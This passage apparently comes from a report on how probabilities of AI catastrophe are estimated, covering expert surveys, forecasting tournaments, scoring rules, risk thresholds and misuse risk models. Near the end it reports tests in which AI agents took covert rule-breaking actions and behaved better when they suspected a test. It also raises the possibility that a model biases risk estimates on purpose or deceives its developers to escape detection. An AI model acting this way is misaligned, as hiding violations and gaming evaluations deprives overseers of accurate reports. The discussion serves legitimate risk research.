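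These checks can't rule out a difference between those who replied and those who didn't. With a 15% response rate, a median of 5% shows only that about 7.5% of the people invited put the risk at 5% or more. Still, the surveys probably give a fair picture of what AI researchers would say if asked. They don't measure how much those researchers know about extinction, and AI Impacts did not score anyone's answers. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She values them mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

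Other groups give quite different answers to much the same question. The audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% before the speakers began. They had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and the organisers had added the condition that AI development would continue unimpeded. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. These answers are hardly independent evidence, since the models learn from human-written text, including text about these surveys.

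### From 2% to one in 30 million

People who rarely use probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, quotes a test of this by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI asked 912 college graduates for the percentage probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, FRI first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability in the form "1 in X". The median answer was one in 30 million.

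The two medians differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one of the question formats must produce answers that are wrong by orders of magnitude. A regulator using a threshold of one in a million would find the risk 20,000 times above it with one format and 30 times below it with the other. The lightning example probably pulled the answers down, but percentages may push them up, because hardly anyone would think of writing 0.00001%. AI researchers and experienced forecasters may be less easily swayed, but the test is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks for such a probability in only one format.

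### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved much more effort than a survey. Some of its 169 participants were experts on the threats in question, and others were "superforecasters", who had an unusually good record of forecasting shorter-term events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants could earn rewards from June to October 2022 for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

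FRI could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, so for the long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In earlier trials, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method worked as well as ordinary scoring. Its supporters assume that more effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth, and that seeking the truth is the best way to predict what other careful forecasters will say.

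Neither assumption is safe for forecasts of extinction. A participant who thinks the risk is 0.01% but expects the others to settle on 0.4% does better by writing 0.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published medians now give everybody in a future tournament an obvious starting figure. A second tournament might then produce a narrower range of estimates without any new evidence.

The participants also wrote down their reasons, few of which involved a quantitative model. One was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. In a follow-up study, FRI found that much of the disagreement came from differences in how people see the world generally, not just AI. More months of debate would probably not have led them to agree.

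### Who underestimated AI progress

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
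| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about one in 500. But all four depended largely on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. For a single outcome, the experts' average probability was only about two and a half times the superforecasters'.

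The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about carbon capture. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Individual participants did worse than both a rule that assumed nothing would change and a rule that continued existing trends.

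Accuracy also had almost no correlation with how worried participants were about extinction. This makes it hard to use the record on AI benchmarks to argue that the experts' 3% is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Short-term skill may still be relevant, because 38 questions measure each participant's skill only roughly, and that imprecision makes a real correlation look smaller.

More recent forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the survey closed. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was that AI would solve 40% of a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems,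 and it solved 40.7%. The forecasters' one large miss in that survey was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected.

### Later panels and a study of catastrophe

FRI now runs LEAP, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and compares their forecasts with what happens. In late spring 2026, it asked them about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's people, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. That threshold is about 800 million deaths, well short of extinction.

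The panel's forecasts on other questions are easier to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. A published index of democracy will help settle that question. The panel disagrees a lot even on well-defined questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 round in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

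Panel questions are also easy to misread. One LEAP question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average prediction was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first published this as a 23% probability of rapid progress and corrected it after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. If every panellist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would put the probability that most would choose it at zero.

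*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about a much milder kind of catastrophe than extinction. The survey used the Delphi method, with three anonymous rounds in the autumn of 2025. For each of 24 types of risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so an expert could consider such a catastrophe likely without worrying about extinction.

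The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations take no new precautions. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, 21.5%, which fell to 12% if governments and companies adopt practical safeguards. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way because the risks are probably correlated.

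Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through channels they could track, and 163 of them took part. Others joined through an open form or professional contacts. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, which may well be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues did not test anyone's calibration, and they write that the probabilities express beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, but that comparison requires accurate probabilities, which they do not claim to have.

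| Source | Who answered | Event | Result | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% | None |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 10% | None |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% | For predicting other participants |
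| FRI tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% | For predicting other participants |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 34 to 163 experts per risk | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar by 2030 | Means of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | None |

### Reference class, theory and skill

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a forecaster could justify her estimate to a sceptic with past events, a theory, or her own forecasting record, and argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

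Past events can help forecasters even when a case looks unique. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped organise the FRI tournament, has pointed out that although a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations or with countries leaving other treaties. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us judge the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

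Most attempts at a theory try to predict when AI will match people. Some assume that such an AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Nobody has tested that assumption the way astronomers test the law of gravity, and even if it is right, it does not give the probability of people losing control of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is no reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. They give the example of someone who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, however, because milestones occur often enough to show who is good at predicting them. The tournament's results so far support their argument about records, since accuracy on milestone questions did not show whose view of extinction to trust.

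### Catching a forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare risks for an entire career without any scoring rule revealing it.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that she answers 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. F is better by construction, and they ask how many questions it would take for F to have a 95% chance of the better score.

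Take first the Brier score, which the Montserrat analysts used. If the true probability is *p* and G answers 1%, her expected score is worse than F's by

(0.01 − *p*)²

Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so G's average disadvantage over all questions is about 0.01³/3, or 0.0000003, on the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability she gave to what happened. On this score, G's average disadvantage is about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025. Luck on the other questions easily hides differences this small. For a floor of ε, the number of questions needed to detect the difference grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score. At ε = 0.01, that gives their figures of about 100 million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

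The formulas are right, although they leave out constant factors, and a fuller calculation for the logarithmic score gives about two billion. But the set-up makes G unusually hard to detect, because she and F answer different questions, so most of the gap between their scores comes from luck on questions where they would have agreed. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either scoring rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%.

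An examiner could simply ask about rare events. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5%, which is the rule of three again. So 300 questions are enough to show that her probabilities are too high, if the events are really much rarer than she thinks. For somebody who always says 3%, like the median AI expert, 100 questions would do. For the superforecasters' 0.38% it would take about 790. This is a lot of work for one person, but a forecasting platform could manage it. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of exaggeration undetectable.

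The 300 questions would show that the average probability is below 1%, but not whether it is one in 1,000 or one in a million. The events also have to be independent, which they would not be if all 300 questions were about the same war. A forecaster who is accurate about coups, dam failures and epidemics may also know nothing useful about extinction from AI. The same doubt applies to Cooke's test questions for volcanologists.

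### What the numbers are good for

Hickman, the Metaculus employee who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks a number is still better than a phrase like "very unlikely", which people interpret differently. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Its forecasters gave a probability of 34% within days, 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still dismissing the possibility. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a group can revise a number sensibly as evidence arrives, at least where there is plenty of evidence. But this is only one example, and the invasion was much more like past events than human extinction would be.

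Hickman also imagines an optimist who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack then shut down the US power grid for a day, the optimist, who had given this a 1% chance, would raise her estimate of extinction to one in 1,000. The pessimist, who had given it an 80% chance, would raise his only to 10.2%. Hickman argues that we can see what each of them expected by comparing these changes.

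The optimist's figures contradict each other. If she sees a 1% chance of an event that would bring her to one in 1,000, her estimate before the event must be at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, ten times what she said. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if she had only called extinction very unlikely. But consistency is a weak test. The pessimist's numbers are consistent, and they could still be badly wrong.

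In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. A ten-year forecast of extinction barely meets that standard. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that the risk over the next decade is 10% or 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, the probability she assigns to the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to 47%. Evidence about the steps towards extinction could change her estimate more, if the forecasters specified those steps beforehand.

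Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that worried experts say they are worried without giving numbers. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A government can learn from this what the researchers want without any probability. Grace answers that every policy on AI is a bet on the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

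One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. It can ask for the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, but it's unclear what "nobody intervenes" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. Most surveys leave respondents to guess how much safety work to assume. Saeri and colleagues asked about two scenarios, but they described them briefly and acknowledge that experts probably imagined different policies.

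### Errors in both directions

There are good reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear it are more likely to join the safety community. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high estimate has become a sign of commitment in that community. Forecasting attracts people from the effective altruism movement, where extinction gets a lot of attention. Once a respected person has said 5%, others may keep their own estimates close to that figure.

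People who know little about a disaster can also overestimate its probability because they don't want to sound overconfident. Titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed cautiously says 5%, which is about 700 times the scientific estimate of roughly one in 14,000.

The logarithmic score also discourages very low estimates, because anyone who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster will report a figure near the top of her range, but often that is the right figure to report. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the overall probability is the average, about 5%. A regulator who cares about expected deaths needs that average, for the same reason that reactor analysts compare their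 mean estimate with the safety goals.

Other biases could make the estimates too low. People tend to assume that the future will resemble the present, and they may avoid thinking about a risk that frightens them. Forecasters who expected slow progress in AI may have underestimated the probability of extinction as a result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. That could bias the risk estimate in either direction, because such researchers may expect AI systems to be both more powerful and safer.

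Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the reasons why such estimates might be too low, because they find them less persuasive and think that people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers. This argument about the burden of proof gives no reason to believe that the true risk is lower than the surveys suggest. As another reader pointed out, anyone who considers all such estimates unreliable should also hesitate before claiming, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk.

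### Breaking the question into steps

Reactor analysts got better estimates by working from the failures of individual parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try something similar for AI. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
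- People reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four steps fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on. The table gives some imaginary people's estimates of the chance of success at each step.

| | Scientific barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Detection | Humanity is destroyed |
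|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's result is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues do not claim to know which row is right, but they argue that an estimate below 5% requires a lot of confidence. Somebody who gives the first two steps together an 80% chance of success must still give safe goals or detection more than a 75% chance of saving humanity. For an estimate below one in a million, each of the four steps would need about a 97% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had failed.

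These figures are not comparable with the surveys' estimates for 2100, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction. The long period matters most for detection. Even if detection has a 99.9% chance of working each year, there is a 95% chance that it will fail at least once in 3,000 years.

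Breaking a forecast into steps can also mislead. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed six stages with a 50% chance of surviving each. Titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked how closely the stages were connected, since a candidate who gets through several of them is likely to get through the next. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this error formally by making each probability depend on the earlier failures, but whoever estimates the probabilities still has to take those failures into account. For example, an AI system that deceives its developers about its goals may also be good at escaping detection.

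The greatest difference from a reactor is the source of the numbers. Engineers can count how often a valve sticks, but nobody has a record of bans on powerful AI that lasted for thousands of years, or of systems that could have destroyed humanity and didn't. Multiplying four guesses does not make them better supported, and errors in the same direction compound. If someone's estimate of the chance of failure is 1.5 times too high at each of the four steps, the result is about five times too high.

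Even so, the steps make it easier to find out what two people disagree about, and evidence may settle some of those disagreements. The record of AI progress, for example, is direct evidence about whether scientific barriers will stop powerful AI. If it convinces the moderate optimist that they won't, her estimate doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%, and further AI progress can't raise it any more through that step. The rest of her estimate depends on bans, goals and detection, and she is still guessing the probabilities for those.

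## Frontier AI systems: attempts to calculate a risk

The surveys and tournaments asked how likely AI is to end humanity. A regulator deciding about one new AI system could use a narrower figure, such as the chance that criminals will use it to cause a billion dollars of damage within a year. That should be easier to estimate than the chance of extinction, because cyberattacks happen every day and some victims report them.

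Researchers have built models that produce risk estimates for frontier AI systems. The most detailed one starts from test scores and incident records, but it needs expert judgement at almost every later step, and its developers advise against using its exact numbers for decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, found that nobody can yet check models of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened and records of near misses are poor.

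### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold concerns what the system can do. For instance, if it can give a novice real help with making a biological weapon, the developer has to add safeguards before releasing it. Testers can check for this capability without knowing how many people would misuse the system.

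Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because harm is what people care about. But in 2024 they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a system. They advised companies to choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when making decisions.

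Setting the capability threshold still requires a probability. Suppose a government will accept at most an extra one in 1,000 chance per year of a major attack, and 100 people a year would attempt one with help from AI. The help can then raise each person's chance of success by at most about one in 100,000, and the developer would set the capability threshold where the help reaches that limit. If 1,000 people would try, the limit falls to about one in a million. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was.

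The choice of comparison can also change the result. For a risk that already exists, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes. But the increase will look small if a company compares its new system with similar ones its rivals already sell. Each company could then add a little risk and call it negligible, much as each town could ignore its share of the deaths from a chemical.

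Even a perfect risk estimate would not determine where a regulator should set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

### What has changed since 2024

In the autumn of 2024, researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 379 experts what they thought of such thresholds, and 166 responded (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

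| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a problem | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A system that exceeds a risk threshold may not be released | 0.00 |

The experts wanted companies to take risk estimates into account, but on average they had no view on whether an estimate should be able to stop a release. One member of the public wrote in a parallel consultation that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." The survey is not fully independent of the 2024 advice because Schuett helped write both. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made them seem more popular than they are.

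The European Union took a similar approach in its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may do so in numbers, broad bands or words. They must define levels of risk by what a model can do, and may also include risk estimates. They also have to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, allow a safety margin, and hold a model back if the risk is not acceptable. The code does not set a maximum probability. It calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them and that experts disagree about what they are.

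California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson and colleagues. This gives companies a threshold for severity but not for probability, because "plausibly" could mean one in ten or one in a million.

### A ransomware attack in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the general method, which should lead to a claim such as "X% probability of more than $Y in damage per year."

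Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks. In this scenario, a skilled criminal group breaks into a small company's computers, encrypts its files and threatens to publish copies. The model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance that the attack succeeds, the researchers split it into steps from a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining access or moving from one computer to another. They then multiply the chance of each step given that the one before it worked, as is done along one path of a reactor's event tree. However, real criminals can change their methods when a step fails.

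The researchers first estimated all these factors for criminals who get no useful help from AI. They used figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press, and a specialist reviewed the results. The records are poor because criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. Sources also give very different values for the same statistic.

To measure what AI can do, they then chose two public sets of 40 hacking tasks each, one of competition puzzles and the other of flaws in real software. When they ran the risk model in October 2025, the best scores they used were 55% on the puzzles and 12.5% on the real flaws. Newer systems may score much higher, but new scores can be added without changing the model's structure.

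The difficult part was working out what a score means for crime. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated each factor's new value given an AI system that could solve a particular task and all easier ones. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert could have to make 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, discussing their first answers and then revising them in private.

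Some answers were odd. One expert's value with AI was only a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. The researchers compared the experts' ranges with the group's average, but did not test their accuracy against known answers.

Finally, a computer picked one of the nine experts at random, giving each equal weight, drew a value for each factor from within that expert's stated uncertainty, and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times. Because each run used only one expert's estimates, an expert who was pessimistic about several factors was pessimistic about all of them in the same run.

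| Input | Where it came from | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on the hacking tasks | Test runs | Measured |
| Difficulty of the puzzles | Fastest human team's time | Measured |
| Difficulty of the real flaws | Rankings by AI models, partly checked by an expert | Judged |
| Attacks and damage without AI | Incident data, case studies and an expert's corrections | Partly measured |
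| Chance of each step without AI | Sparse data and an expert's corrections | Mostly judged |
| Effect of AI on each factor | Nine experts | Judged |
| Criminals' access to AI | Assumed to be complete, with no working safeguards | Assumed |

Most of the measured inputs describe either AI systems in tests or crime committed without AI. Experts use their judgement to estimate the link between the two, which determines how much harm the AI adds.

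Small disagreements about that link lead to large differences in the estimate. If 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $50 million a year. That rises to $143 million if AI increases each of the four factors by 30%, and to $800 million if AI doubles each of them.

The researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts and answer the same questions. Its probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of criminals were up to 70% lower, and the human and AI estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

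The results from the human experts were also very skewed, with an average above the range that contained the middle half of the simulated results. If eight experts expect damage of $100 million and one expects $5 billion, the average is $644 million, more than six times what eight of the nine expect. The average is still the right figure for expected damage, but in this example its accuracy depends largely on whether one expert is right.

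For the other eight attacks, the researchers used only the simulated experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers. In the models, AI appeared to increase the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduce it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect that the reduction was partly an error, because the simulated experts often left out the rare, very costly cases that the starting figures included. Jackson and colleagues see a more basic problem with using AI models to estimate the risk from AI, since a very capable model might give biased answers on purpose.

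Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative. They hope that other specialists will dispute particular numbers, which would be impossible if the results were only a label such as "high risk". The models may also help companies choose between defences. As with reactors, two models can give very different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most.

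The nine scenarios also leave out many possible attacks, so Jackson and colleagues think that such models may give only a lower bound on the risk. If the inputs are sound, a lower bound can help a regulator who has to show that a risk is above a de minimis line, but not a developer who has to show that it is below.

### Separating the story from the odds

A risk model can include only the disasters that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main weakness in estimates of AI risk. A company testing a new drug knows what liver damage looks like and mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it, but nobody has a full list of what could go wrong with AI.

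Carpenter and colleagues propose dividing the work between two groups. One group writes detailed accounts of disasters that have never happened, including what could cause them and what might stop them. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimate how likely each disaster is and what it would cost. Officials combine the results, and the process starts again with new scenarios. The two groups should work independently, which seems sensible because someone who has spent months writing about a disaster may come to think it likely.

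In the simplest model, disasters happen at random at some average yearly rate, and the expected loss per year is that rate multiplied by the average loss per disaster.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 500 | $10 billion | $20 million |
| B | 1 in 5,000 | $200 billion | $40 million |
| C | 1 in 50,000 | $5 trillion | $100 million |

The underwriters' expected losses total $160 million a year, whereas counting only past disasters would give zero. Most of the $160 million comes from scenario C, whose probability is the hardest to check. If C is ten times as likely as they estimated, the total rises to just over $1 billion a year.

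The proposal has a precedent in terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a radioactive car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and it specified the time and wind direction. It did not ask them to estimate how likely such an attack was. Underwriters who had to estimate the probability of an AI disaster would have a harder job, because they would have no past claims to learn from.

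Another difficulty is that adding detail to a story lowers its probability. A bomb at one street corner on one Tuesday is far less likely than a similar bomb somewhere in the country that year. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed stories to restrain exaggerated fears, because underwriters will give most of them very low probabilities. Those probabilities may be right for each story, but a regulator needs the probability of the whole category, so somebody has to judge how many similar stories there are.

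### A randomised trial with novices

Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, so there is even less data on them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) acknowledges that a model of such attacks cannot be tested against past cases. The model's probabilities for each stage are therefore experts' prior beliefs, collected in a structured way.

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) relies more on software. A program estimates the chance that each step of an AI model's instructions would work by comparing the step with the 20 most similar examples. It then multiplies these chances and weights the result by the expected number of casualties. The paper reports that errors of about 10% in the step probabilities change the final score by only about 1%. Presumably, errors in opposite directions cancel out. But if the program overestimated the probability of each of ten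 steps by 10%, the product would be 2.6 times its correct value.

Experiments with people can replace some of this guesswork. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports a randomised trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Four people in the AI group completed the main series of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

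This does not show that AI was useless. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have missed a doubling of the completion rate about 70% of the time. The people with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For a typical task, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is probably the best evidence of its kind, but a risk model based on it still gives a very wide range of estimates. Suppose an attack requires five steps like those in the trial, each fairly unlikely to succeed without AI. If AI makes each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it makes the whole attack about five times as likely to succeed. At the ends of the range for the 1.4 figure, AI makes the attack about a fifth as likely or more than 120 times as likely to succeed. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, and it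 could not measure how many people would want to attempt an attack.

### From a test rate to a real-world probability

Developers and government institutes also measure how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, take unauthorised actions. They give an agent a job and some rules, then count the runs in which it breaks them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports tests for covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 13% of test runs before extra training and 0.4% after it.

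These are real frequencies that other people can check, but they apply only to the tests. Testers choose situations that tempt a system to misbehave, and most everyday work doesn't involve such situations. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 0.4% of test runs, customers give it a million tasks a day, and one violation in 100,000 causes serious harm. If every task were like the tests, the agent would break the rules 4,000 times a day and cause serious harm about every 25 days. If only one task in 10,000 resembles the tests, it would cause serious harm about once in 700 years. Choosing between these estimates requires measuring how often real work resembles the tests.

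Other differences could make the real rate higher or lower than the test rate. Testers sometimes switch off a developer's safeguards to see how the system behaves without them, which makes the test rate higher than the rate in normal use. But a system may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Schoen and colleagues found that the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and that they took fewer covert actions when they suspected this. Part of the drop from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

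Even if a system completes 3,000 test runs without a violation, the rule of three implies only that its violation rate in such tests is probably below one in 1,000. That bound may no longer hold after the developer retrains the system.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat test scores as one input to a risk model. The model also has to include who uses the system, what they want, how well potential victims can defend themselves, and how much harm follows. A score of 90% on a hacking test should not be read as a 90% probability of any event outside the test.

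### What "very low" means

Developers publish the results of their tests in a system card, a technical report that accompanies a new model. They generally describe the risk that the model itself will act against people's interests in words rather than numbers. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 alongside the model's system card. The report assessed the risk that the model would sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, and rated it very low but not negligible.

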